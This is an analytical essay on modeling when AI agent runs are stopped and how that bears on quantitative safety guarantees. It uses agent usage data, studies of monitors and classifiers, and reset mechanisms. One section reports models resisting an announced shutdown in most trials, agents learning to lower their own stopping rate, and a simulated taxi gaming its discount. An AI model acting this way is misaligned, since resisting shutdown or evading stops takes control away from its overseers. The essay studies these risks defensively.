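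A language model agent can keep working when its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, fills up, so the window isn't another fixed limit on the length of a run. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. In 7.8 percent of sessions, the agent shortened or summarized its older messages to make room and then carried on, up to 40 times in the most extreme cases. Those sessions used 44 percent of all tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so a filling context window is typical of long runs.

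Scheduled reviews can also make the termination rate rise. Suppose an operator checks every 100 steps and switches every system off at each check, and a run begins at a random point between two checks. Its chance of ending at the next step is 1 percent at the start, 2 percent after 50 steps and 10 percent after 90. If the reviewer lets some runs continue, the survival function is flat between reviews and drops at each one. For runs that begin right after a review, a 63.4 percent chance of being stopped at each review gives the same survival probability as γ = 0.99 at steps 100, 200 and so on. Just before the first review, though, every run is still going, whereas γ = 0.99 implies that only 37 percent are.

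An automatic monitor's alarm rate combines false alarms and true ones. False alarms could have a fixed chance at every step, in which case the time until the first one would follow a geometric distribution. True alarms come when the system is close to failure, so they also break the independence assumption.

Power cuts and random component faults come closest to the geometric model. But new parts fail more often because of manufacturing defects and old parts because of wear, and a program that slowly fills its memory becomes more likely to crash the longer it runs.

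These are also the stops that engineers try hardest to remove. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains how to build agents that survive failures during tasks lasting days or weeks. Later in the robotics study, when a usage limit blocked a Claude session, the researchers immediately reran it through another service. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, across many sessions. Such a deployment has no planned end, so its survival function stays near 1 until someone decides to stop it.

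If several independent mechanisms can end a run, it reaches step t only if none of them has stopped it, so the run's survival function is the product of theirs. Run lengths don't follow a geometric distribution just because one of the mechanisms has a constant rate. For example, if power cuts end a run with probability 0.0001 per step and the job otherwise takes exactly 500 steps, 95 percent of runs end at step 500.

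### Who stops a coding agent?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on human interruptions and agents' own pauses. It analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. The researchers could follow whole workflows in Claude Code, where they timed each turn from when the agent started working to when it stopped, whether because it had finished, asked a question or been interrupted.

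New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupt about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupt about 9 percent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Anthropic attributes both increases to users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting. The rate of human stops therefore depends on how experienced the supervisor is.

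Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The list covers only the common ones:

| Why people interrupt | Share | Why the agent stops itself | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent is slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
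| They have had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They want to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Few of these reasons fit a constant rate. Impatience with a slow agent builds up over the turn, while questions about a vague request presumably come early. Approval requests come just before particular actions. Of the listed reasons for interrupting, only a change of requirements looks like an outside cause. It accounts for 5 percent of interruptions and ends fewer than one turn in 200.

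Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), however, found more interruptions than questions in Claude Code sessions that open-source developers had chosen to publish. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, and the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent. On those figures, more than 90 percent of turns end with neither an interruption nor a question, so the length of the work mostly determines the survival function.

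### Testing the geometric model

The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds, and over a few months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42.

These two numbers are enough to test a constant stopping rate. With a median of 45 seconds, the share of turns still going halves every 45 seconds. It takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 halvings to get down to one in 1,000, so the 99.9th percentile should be

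45 seconds × 9.97 ≈ 7.5 minutes,

about a sixth of the real value. Under the same model, a turn would last 45 minutes with probability 2^(−60), or about one in a billion billion. Choosing a different constant doesn't help. A rate low enough to put the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes gives a median of four and a half minutes.

A Weibull distribution allows the rate to change. Its survival function is

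G(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k),

where b sets the time scale and k the shape. At k = 1 the stopping rate is constant, above 1 it rises and below 1 it falls. Since (t/b)^k must equal ln 2 at the median and ln 1,000 at the 99.9th percentile, dividing one condition by the other removes b and gives

k = ln(ln 1,000 / ln 2) / ln(42 minutes / 45 seconds) ≈ 0.57.

Using 45 minutes instead of 42 gives 0.56. On this curve, the stopping rate is 0.9 percent per second at the median and 0.16 percent at 42 minutes. The longer a turn has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next second, whereas a single job of known length becomes more likely to end as it nears completion.

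The survival function also changed over time. With the autumn's 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes, k would have been 0.66. An operator who had set γ from the median would have seen no reason to change it, even though the longest turns had nearly doubled in length.

A deployment can last longer than one turn, however, because the user often replies after an interruption or a question, and the agent continues in the same session with the same files. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The duration of a turn also doesn't determine how many steps it contains. For example, Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times faster, which makes a turn take less time without removing any of its actions.

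### The same test on other records

Other data from 2026 allow the same comparison. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent traces at the University of Washington, covers 665,453 steps by Claude and OpenAI's Codex. It times each request from the user's input to the agent's final response, which is roughly one turn. For each source, the table compares the actual upper percentile with the one implied by the median under a constant rate. The last column gives the shape parameter of the Weibull curve through the median and the actual percentile.

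| Data | Median | Percentile | Constant rate | Actual | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code turns (Anthropic) | 45 s | 99.9th | 7.5 min | 42 min | 0.57 |
| Claude Code turns (Baumann and colleagues) | 20 s | 99.9th | 3.3 min | 55 min | 0.45 |
| Claude and Codex requests (SyFI TraceLab) | 26 s | 99th | 2.9 min | 37 min | 0.43 |
| Copilot turns (Liu and colleagues) | 63 s | 90th | 3.5 min | 6.5 min | 0.66 |
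| Copilot model calls per turn | 4.5 | 90th | 15 | 16 | 0.95 |
| Copilot model calls per session | 15 | 90th | 50 | 101 | 0.63 |

When time is measured in seconds, the termination rate falls as time passes in every source. Copilot's mean turn lasts 396 seconds, which is longer than the 90th percentile of 392 seconds. If the rate were constant, the mean would be at the 63rd percentile.

A discount factor applies per step, and a model call is a natural choice of step. Measured in model calls, the lengths of Copilot turns look almost geometric, at least up to the 90th percentile. Part of the reason is that a turn can last a long time without containing many steps. The median tool call takes 166 milliseconds, but the average is 16.7 seconds because a few builds and terminal commands run for minutes.

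The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because the table's figures for Copilot turns seem to be averages within each session (a single turn can't contain 4.5 calls), and averaging hides variation. Elsewhere Liu and colleagues report a median of 3 calls per turn, and dividing their total calls by total turns gives a mean of 8. A geometric distribution with a mean of 8 has a median of 6. Whole sessions clearly depart from a geometric distribution, even when measured in model calls.

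Anthropic also reports that each prompt leads to around ten actions on average, "and sometimes over 100". If the number of actions per prompt followed a geometric distribution with a mean of ten, about one prompt in 38,000 would lead to more than 100. We can't tell whether the data fit that distribution without knowing how often prompts lead to more than 100 actions.

An operator might choose γ to match the average length of a run instead of the median, since the effective horizon is an average. In the TraceLab data, the average request lasts 3.7 minutes. A constant termination probability with that average would put the 90th percentile at 8.5 minutes and the 99th at 17, but the actual values are 5.5 and 37. Discounting with this γ therefore gives too much weight to failures a few minutes into a request and far too little to later ones. At 37 minutes, 1 percent of requests are still running,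 but a constant termination probability would leave only 0.004 percent, so the weight on failures at that point is more than 200 times too small.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours, and that employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents run at once. These totals add up many turns, so they measure how much agents run but not how long any one turn lasts, and we can't use them to determine how deployments end.

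Similarly, the usual figure for self-driving cars, the average distance between human takeovers, can't show whether the takeover rate is constant, because any average is compatible with a constant rate. A test also needs the median or, better still, an upper percentile. Under a constant rate, the median is 69 percent of the average. A fleet that drives both on highways and in cities would probably fail this test, because it combines a low takeover rate with a high one. Takeovers also often respond to what the car is doing, so even a constant rate wouldn't make them independent of danger.

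### Why mixtures have a falling rate

The overall stopping rate can fall over time even if each run's rate never changes. Suppose each run has a constant rate λ, which differs between users and tasks. Runs with a high rate tend to end early, so those still going after a while mostly have low rates.

For an explicit formula, let λ follow a gamma distribution with density

p(λ) = β^α · λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ) / Γ(α),

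where α and β are positive numbers and the mean rate is α/β. A run with rate λ is still going at time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over all runs gives

G(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) p(λ) dλ = β^α/Γ(α) · ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)λ) dλ.

The last integral has the same form as a gamma density with β + t in place of β. Since a density integrates to 1, the integral equals Γ(α)/(β + t)^α, and so

G(t) = (β/(β + t))^α.

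The same step shows that among runs still going at time t, the rates follow a gamma distribution with β + t in place of β. Their mean, α/(β + t), is the overall stopping rate at that time. Schultheis and colleagues give both formulas for one run whose rate is unknown, and the algebra is the same for many runs with different rates.

With α ≈ 2.27 and β ≈ 126 seconds, this curve passes through the median of 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile of 42 minutes. The overall rate falls from 1.8 percent per second at the start to 0.09 percent per second at 42 minutes.

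The result holds for any mixture of constant rates, not just a gamma mixture. The overall rate at time t is the average of λ over the runs still going. The derivative of that average with respect to t is minus the variance of λ among those runs, so the rate falls as long as the remaining runs differ in λ.

The data from Baumann and colleagues look like a simpler mixture, of two groups of turns that each end at a constant rate. The 90th percentile is under a minute and a half, which fits a single constant rate with a median of 20 seconds (it predicts 66 seconds), but the 99.9th percentile is 55 minutes. No Weibull curve fits all three numbers, since the one in the table would put the 90th percentile at almost five minutes. A mixture does fit them if 99 percent of turns average 28 seconds and the remaining 1 percent average 24 minutes. It has a median of 20 seconds, a 90th percentile of 68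 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. After five minutes, 99.7 percent of the turns still going belong to the long group, and the overall rate of ending has dropped from 3.5 percent per second to 0.08 percent. Someone who checked only the shortest 90 percent of turns would have accepted the geometric model.

Anthropic's study of expertise provides direct evidence that users differ. A typical prompt from a novice leads to about five actions, and one from an expert leads to about 12. The gap remains after controlling for type of work, task value, occupation and model family. In an equal mix of two geometric distributions with these means, 0.65 percent of turns have more than 50 actions, compared with 0.19 percent in a single geometric distribution with the same overall mean. Liu and colleagues also sort users and turns into types with very different lengths, but they formed the groups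 using the amount of activity per turn, so part of that difference results from the grouping itself.

None of this rules out a termination rate that really falls within each turn. If long runs are no more dangerous than short ones, the cause of the fall doesn't matter for a discounted claim, because the real risk E[G(τ)] depends only on the overall survival function. But if experts give their agents work that is both longer and riskier, the overall survival function is not enough to determine the risk.

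### A lesson from failure rates

Research on how often AI agents fail at tasks has also moved from a constant failure rate to a falling one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed a constant rate, using task data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data and found a shape below 1, meaning a falling failure rate, for every model. The shape was about 0.37 for human testers and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

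Those numbers describe failure at a task as a function of the time a human would need for it, while the Claude Code numbers describe when a turn ends, for whatever reason. Any resemblance between the 0.57 for turns and the values for models is a coincidence, but Ord's reasoning applies to both. He points out that a distribution with an extra parameter always fits better, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded him. He changed his mind because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A Weibull curve can be fitted to any two points, so fitting one proves very little, and the case for a falling stopping rate depends on finding it in several independent sources.

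As the earlier paper had warned in a footnote, a mix of easy and hard tasks can also make the overall failure rate fall.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull model with the logistic one that METR uses, and each fitted seven of the AI models better. The two nearly coincide for success rates between 20 and 80 percent. But Ord notes that the longest task an agent can complete with 99 percent reliability is 20 times shorter under the Weibull model. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two apart where failures are rare.

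Stopping times have the same problem. The Weibull curve and the gamma mixture both pass through the median and the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns, but the length that one turn in 100,000 exceeds is 1.7 hours under the Weibull curve and 5.6 hours under the gamma mixture. A constant rate with the same median gives 12 minutes. Unlike task failures, stops are easy to collect in large numbers. Copilot's sample contains 95 million turns from a single week, about 950 of which exceed the one-in-100,000 length, so its operator can read that length from the data without choosing a curve.

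## What if the stop depends on what the system is doing?

Even a complete record of run lengths isn't enough to turn a discounted claim into a real risk. Splitting the risk by the step at which the system would fail gives

P(τ ≤ T) = Σ P(τ = t)·P(T ≥ t | τ = t).

The last factor is the chance that a run reaches step t, given that it would fail there. Under independence, this equals the share of all runs that reach step t, but without independence the two can differ greatly. Suppose run lengths are exactly geometric with γ = 0.99, and 1 percent of runs would fail at step 300. About 4.9 percent of all runs reach that step, so under independence the risk is 0.05 percent. With the same record of run lengths, the risk is 1 percent if every run that would fail is among those 4.9 percent, and zero if none of them is.

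### A continuation probability for each state and action

The coin still works if its bias depends on the situation. Before each action takes effect, the operator looks at the state s and the chosen action a, and lets the run continue with probability γ(s, a). On a given path of states and actions, the run reaches a failure at step τ only if all τ tosses come up "continue". Averaging over the paths gives

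P(τ ≤ T) = E[γ(s_0, a_0)·γ(s_1, a_1)· … ·γ(s_(τ−1), a_(τ−1))],

where a path that never fails counts as zero. If γ(s, a) is the same everywhere, the product is γ^τ. The recursion changes just as little. With v(s) = 1 in the unsafe set, and a the action that the policy takes in s, it reads

v(s) = γ(s, a)·Σ M(s, s′)·v(s′)

everywhere else. The value v(s) is still the exact probability of a failure before the stop. The proof needs only a weaker kind of independence: once the state and action are known, the toss must give no further information about where the action leads. Milosevic and colleagues' survival draws have this form, with γ·α(s, a) as the continuation probability.

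White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, drops even that condition by letting the discount γ(s, a, s′) depend on the next state too. This can describe a supervisor who steps in when they see where an action is about to lead. White's purpose was to use one formula for tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. In a chain of three states, for example, moving right from the last state completes the task and returns the agent to the first, so that transition gets a discount of zero. Assigning the zero discount to the first state instead produces wrong values, because the agent can also reach that state by moving left from the second, which doesn't complete the task.

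If γ(s, a) is 1 in some states, a single pass through the recursion may not shrink the gap between two guesses. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives a condition under which enough passes still do. The condition uses a matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities between safe states, each multiplied by its continuation probability. If the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, the solution is unique and repeated passes converge to it. For a finite system, this holds whenever a run from any safe state is certain to eventually end in a stop or a failure.

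### Stops that respond to danger

Take the pump again. A normal pump becomes worn with probability 0.1 at each step, and a worn one fails with probability 0.5 or else goes back to normal. With a constant γ of 0.9, its risk was 27.1 percent. Now suppose an inspector never stops a normal pump but stops a worn one with probability 0.9. The discounted risks a of a normal pump and b of a worn one satisfy

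a = 0.9a + 0.1b

b = 0.1·(0.5a + 0.5).

The first equation gives a = b, and the second then gives 5.3 percent. The solution is unique even though γ is 1 for a normal pump, because the spectral radius is 0.906. Runs now last almost 12 steps on average, compared with 10 under the coin, but the risk is only a fifth of what it was. An operator who set a constant γ to match the new average would calculate a risk of 31 percent, which is far too high.

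This depends on the inspector seeing the wear. If one worn pump in five looks normal and the inspector never stops it, the risk rises from 5.3 to 16.3 percent, and 71 percent of the failures come from that hidden fifth. Better inspection of the visible cases can't help much, because stopping every pump that looked worn would still leave a risk of 11 percent.

The inspector also has to act in time. Suppose a warning sign appears 20 steps before a failure. An inspector who always takes 10 steps to respond prevents every such failure. One who stops the run with probability 0.1 per step after the warning also takes about 10 steps on average, but is too late in 12 percent of cases. If the warning comes only 5 steps ahead, the first inspector prevents nothing and the second still prevents 41 percent of failures. Calculating the risk therefore requires the probability that the delay exceeds the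 time left, not just the average delay, and the state in the recursion has to record how long ago the warning appeared.

Some monitoring systems are designed to review a session after it ends, so they don't affect that session's continuation probability. According to the news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system that examines each session within 30 minutes of its end and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a review can still lead to changes before later sessions.

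### Stops that come mostly in calm runs

The opposite error arises when harmless work finishes quickly and risky work goes on. Suppose 90 percent of runs carry no risk and stop with probability 0.1 at each step. The other 10 percent fail with probability 0.001 at each step and stop with probability 0.001. The average run lasts

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 steps,

counting only stops. To calculate the real risk, treat the type of run as part of the state. A calm run has v = 0, and a risky one has

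v = 0.999 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.999) = 0.50.

One run in ten is risky, so the overall risk is 5 percent. The table compares this with two calculations that ignore the link between stopping and danger.

| Calculation | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Continuation probability depends on the type of run | 5.0% |
| Constant γ matched to the average of 109 steps | 1.0% |
| True distribution of run lengths, assumed independent of danger | 0.6% |

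The constant γ gives an estimate that is a fifth of the real risk. Replacing it with the correct survival function makes the estimate worse, because this calculation is only valid if a run's length and its risk are independent. A tenth of runs are long, and the same runs are risky, so more than 99.9 percent of the runs that reach step 100 are risky. If length and risk were independent, only about a hundredth of runs would be both long and risky.

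An operator who measured run lengths from logs might underestimate the risk even more. If a failure also ends the run, risky runs average about 500 steps instead of 1,000, and the overall average falls to 59. A constant γ matched to a 59-step average gives a risk of only 0.5 percent. More frequent failures shorten the recorded runs, which shortens the assumed horizon.

The overall figure also averages over runs with very different risks. A risky run has a one in two chance of failure. If the operator can tell the types apart at the start, a separate claim for each type is much more informative than one average.

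### How often do people catch danger?

Human review could resemble the pump inspector or the calm-run example, depending on whether people step in more often when a run is dangerous. The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, so the probability that a dangerous command was allowed to go ahead was 0.86.

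People do seem to react to danger, since ordinary users refuse only 3 percent of permission prompts, though these are different people doing different work. But the reaction weakened as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline affects just the part of the run that a discounted claim barely covers. (The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic also used the study to support a change to its own product.)

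That change was to replace most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, at a rate that did not fall during a session. A block is different from a stop, however. Suppose an agent proposes one dangerous command after another, any command that gets through causes a failure, and the classifier catches each one with probability 0.89. If the first catch ended the run, the risk would be 11 percent. If the classifier only blocks the command and the agent goes on to propose ten of them, the risk is

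1 − 0.89^10 = 69 percent.

In the recursion, a block changes the transition probabilities M and leaves γ(s, a) at 1. Anthropic says the agent usually finds a safer way after a block, so ten dangerous proposals in one run would be unusual. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the run still continues.

The testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous. Danger that takes expertise to recognize is presumably harder to catch, and one line of research tries to give supervisors that expertise. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) considers a setting where a person can take over from an agent at any time for a fixed number of steps. It proposes showing the person where the agent performs well and badly, so that they can make an informed choice about when to take over. If this works,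 the explanations change γ(s, a) without changing the agent, so a claim would have to specify what its supervisors know.

Complex work also gets less supervision. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its public API. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

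These figures give some support to the calm-run example, but they don't establish it. People can be involved in a run without stopping it, and in Claude Code they actually interrupt more often as tasks get more complex. The study also doesn't show how the chance of a serious failure changes with complexity. If that chance rises while supervision falls, a constant γ fitted to all the runs together will understate the risk.

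### When the system influences its own stop

So far the policy has been fixed, and γ(s, a) has described how people or other machines respond to it. A new policy visits different states and takes different actions, so it has a different stopping rate even if its supervisors behave as before. Training can be designed to produce this change.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, trained agents for a supervisor who adds up their mistakes. If C is the accumulated cost of those mistakes, the supervisor ends the run at the next step with probability

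1/(1 + exp(b − C)),

where b sets the supervisor's patience. With b = 5, the stopping probability is 0.7 percent for a clean record, 12 percent at a cost of 3 and 50 percent at a cost of 5. If no action has a cost, the stopping rate is constant and the model reduces to ordinary discounting. Otherwise the stop depends on the whole history, but adding C to the state is enough to make a recursion possible again.

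The agent has to infer the costs from when the supervisor stops it. It can learn from every step, including those without a stop. In one experiment, five people marked the points at which they would end a simulated car ride because of continual discomfort, and a model trained on 512 such stops simulated the passenger. An agent that ignored termination earned an average reward of 4.9, while one that learned the costs and used a continuation probability based on them earned 8.3. Without that variable discount, the second agent earned only 5.9.

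The paper argues that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned, because an agent that lasts longer earns more. This helps safety only as far as the supervisor objects to the right things. An agent that learns to avoid passengers' complaints will drive more smoothly, but it has no incentive to avoid a danger that passengers don't notice, and it will be on the road for longer. For the machine that fails with probability 0.0001 per step, cutting the stopping rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the risk about ninefold. A policy that learns to lower its own stopping rate this much raises the overall risk in the same way without becoming more dangerous per step, and a calculation with the old γ will not show the increase.

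Whether an agent gains from a longer run depends on its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes expected reward. A run that has ended earns zero reward, as in the stopped state. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its run at once, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

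Adding the same amount κ to every reward can reverse the agent's choice between policies if the policy affects how long the run lasts. The expected total changes by κ times the expected number of steps, so a positive κ favors longer runs and a negative κ favors shorter ones. With a constant γ, the change is κ/(1 − γ) under every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

White's paper contains an accidental example. A simulated taxi received a penalty at every step until it delivered its passenger. When the discount was zero in the state "at the pickup point with a passenger", the taxi picked up the passenger, then drove back and forth beside the pickup point indefinitely. Each return to that state removed all later penalties from the taxi's calculation, although the penalties continued in the simulation.

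Minimizing risk alone leads to a similar problem. An action with γ(s, a) = 0 makes v(s) = 0, so the lowest-risk policy triggers the stop immediately. To get any work done, designers have to reward the system for working, and a reward that accumulates with every step also gives it an incentive to delay the stop.

More general arguments reach the same conclusion about delay. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result by Turner and colleagues about agents that maximize their long-run average reward. If such an agent can't leave the shutdown state, entering it rules out every other option, and shutdown is the best choice only under a rather particular reward function. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines Elliott Thornley's proof about an agent that can change the probability of its own shutdown. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably lowers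 that probability if it prefers what it expects from continuing, and raises it if it prefers what follows a shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about these outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown. Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the problem reject this assumption.

Thorstad also doubts that current evidence supports strong conclusions about catastrophic risk. In the most comprehensive test he found, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models resisted the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials, perhaps simply because they had been told to finish the problems. An explicit instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0 and 2 percent for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third. In a separate experiment with three leading models,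 clearer instructions eliminated the resistance.

A discounted claim can be wrong even if no catastrophe occurs, so the size of these changes matters in itself. For two of the models, adding one instruction raised the chance that a shutdown took effect from roughly 10 percent to at least 98 percent. A γ measured with one set of instructions may therefore be useless with another.

The choice of learning algorithm also affects whether an agent learns to influence its stops. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes agents whose supervisors sometimes replace a chosen action with another. A stop fits this model if the replacement action is "switch off". Methods that search for the policy with the highest observed reward learn to avoid interventions that reduce their reward. Q-learning values each action as if the agent could freely choose the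 best action afterwards. It converges to the policy that would be best without interventions, so it gives the agent no incentive to prevent them.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on how the training data record a stop. If they record it as a consequence of the agent's chosen action, rather than as a replacement for that action, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it like any other bad outcome. But an agent that ignores interventions will fail to learn that some actions damage its own motors. Even if an agent has no incentive to influence its stops, its stopping rate depends on where its policy takes it, so an operator has to measure that rate again after every retraining.

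## What does the guarantee cover after a stop or a reset?

The calculations so far mostly treat a stop as the end of all risk. But a real stop can cause an accident, some actions still have effects after the run ends, and most systems soon start another run.

### Stops that cause failures

In the earlier formula for harmful stops, every stop had the same probability of causing a failure, but cutting the power is harmless in a parked car and dangerous in a moving one. Let q(s) be the probability that a stop in state s causes a failure. Under geometric stopping, the total risk satisfies

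v(s) = γ·Σ M(s, s′)·v(s′) + (1 − γ)·q(s)

outside the unsafe set. The last term takes the place of the stopped state's zero.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. It points out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe, and it calls for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

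Suppose a moving car crashes with probability 0.00001 at each step, and switching off its controller causes a crash with probability 0.02. At γ = 0.99 the discounted risk is 0.1 percent, but the total risk, including the switch-off, is 2.1 percent. Now suppose a backup takes over at the stop and needs 300 steps to leave the road and park, with the same crash probability per step. The total risk falls to 0.4 percent, and three quarters of that comes from the backup's 300 steps, which a discounted guarantee for the main controller does not cover.

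Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a switch that determines when a simulated six-rotor drone should turn off its rotors and open a parachute. The drone has to stay inside a box of airspace, and without the switch the wind carries it out in about a quarter of flights. The simulated parachute slows only the vertical motion, so the drone can still drift out on its way down. The paper therefore sorts flights both by whether the parachute opened and by whether the drone left the box. A safety claim needs the same two counts, because a flight that ends under a parachute outside the box is a stop and also a failure.

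Standing still isn't always safe. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July in 2026.

### Effects that outlast the run

Stopping a system prevents a later failure only if the system would have had to keep acting to cause it. An agent that has changed a file, sent a message or deployed code may already have done everything needed to cause the failure.

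Suppose an agent has deployed faulty code by step 50, and the fault will corrupt a database at what would be step 5,000. Discounting gives that failure a weight of about 10^(−22). But the run reaches step 50 with probability 0.605, and stopping the agent later doesn't remove the code. If there is a 30 percent chance that nobody finds the fault in time, the risk of corruption is 0.605 × 0.3, or about 18 percent. The recursion gives this answer if q(s) is 0.3 in every state where the faulty code is live. If nobody could undo the damage, q(s) would be 1, and those states would belong in the unsafe set.

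Some agents also schedule their own future activity. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes personal assistants that wake every 30 minutes by default and carry out tasks from a file they have written. They can also edit a second file, which is added to the prompt of every new session. Closing a session doesn't stop the scheduled tasks or prevent the second file from influencing later sessions.

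Less visible settings can persist too. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives examples such as a tool that stays registered under its name until someone removes it and an event subscription that keeps firing until someone cancels it. Wang compared 4,000 runs in which such state could persist to 2,000 that each began with a fresh tool registry. The agents' behavior drifted by about 5 percent on average, while task success stayed between 74 and 75 percent. The stable success rate is reassuring about ordinary performance, but it is too coarse a measure to detect a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

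### What a reset restores

A guarantee for one start state applies to the next run only if that run begins in the same state. At γ = 0.9, the pump from earlier has a discounted risk of 27.1 percent if it starts normal and 57.2 percent if it starts worn. Suppose a reset restarts the controller but leaves the pump as it was. Of the runs that stop without a failure, 8 percent stop with a worn pump, so the next run has a risk of 29.6 percent. A bound that holds from every safe state would still hold after this incomplete reset, but for this pump it would have to be at least 57.2 percent.

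Researchers who train robots without human help have long had this problem. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to bring the robot back to the start, but a robot in an irreversible state stays there until it calls for an outside reset. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent can call a person, who might put an object back within reach of the robot's arm.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested a simulated arm with and without these outside resets. The arm had to move an object to goals closer and closer to the edge of a table. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent, and with resets it stayed at zero. When the researchers added a shelf within reach below the edge, the object left the table just as often but was never lost. The resets relied on a simulator, however, and real robots can't restore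 arbitrary physical states. For example, putting a glass back on the table doesn't repair it if the fall broke it.

Software seems easier to reset because a program can save its state and return to it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for AI agents and found three types.

| Checkpoint | Examples | Restores | Leaves as it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
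| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, task progress, agent's memory | Files, running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files | Running programs, files elsewhere |
| Whole machine | E2B | Files, working memory, running programs | Everything outside the machine |

None of these resets undoes payments, sent mail or changes to remote databases. A partial restore can also create a combination of files and agent state that never existed. If the files return to an earlier version but the agent's record of a successful test remains, the agent will treat untested files as tested. If its state returns to a point before a payment, it may pay again.

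Claude Code's documentation lists similar gaps in its rewind function. The function reverses edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). It also doesn't normally reverse changes from other sessions.

Memory is a harder case because operators often keep it on purpose. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave office assistants the same test requests after different amounts of routine work, with no attacker involved. They counted a violation, such as passing one patient's details to another, only if the same model avoided it with an empty memory. With memory designs that search broadly through old material, 30 to 50 percent of requests eventually led to violations in two simulated offices. With a design that favors recent messages, the share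 stayed flat, often at 10 to 20 percent. These figures apply to the chosen requests and don't estimate how often violations happen in deployment. For a discounted claim, the trend matters more than the figures, because a bound measured on an agent's first run may not hold for its hundredth.

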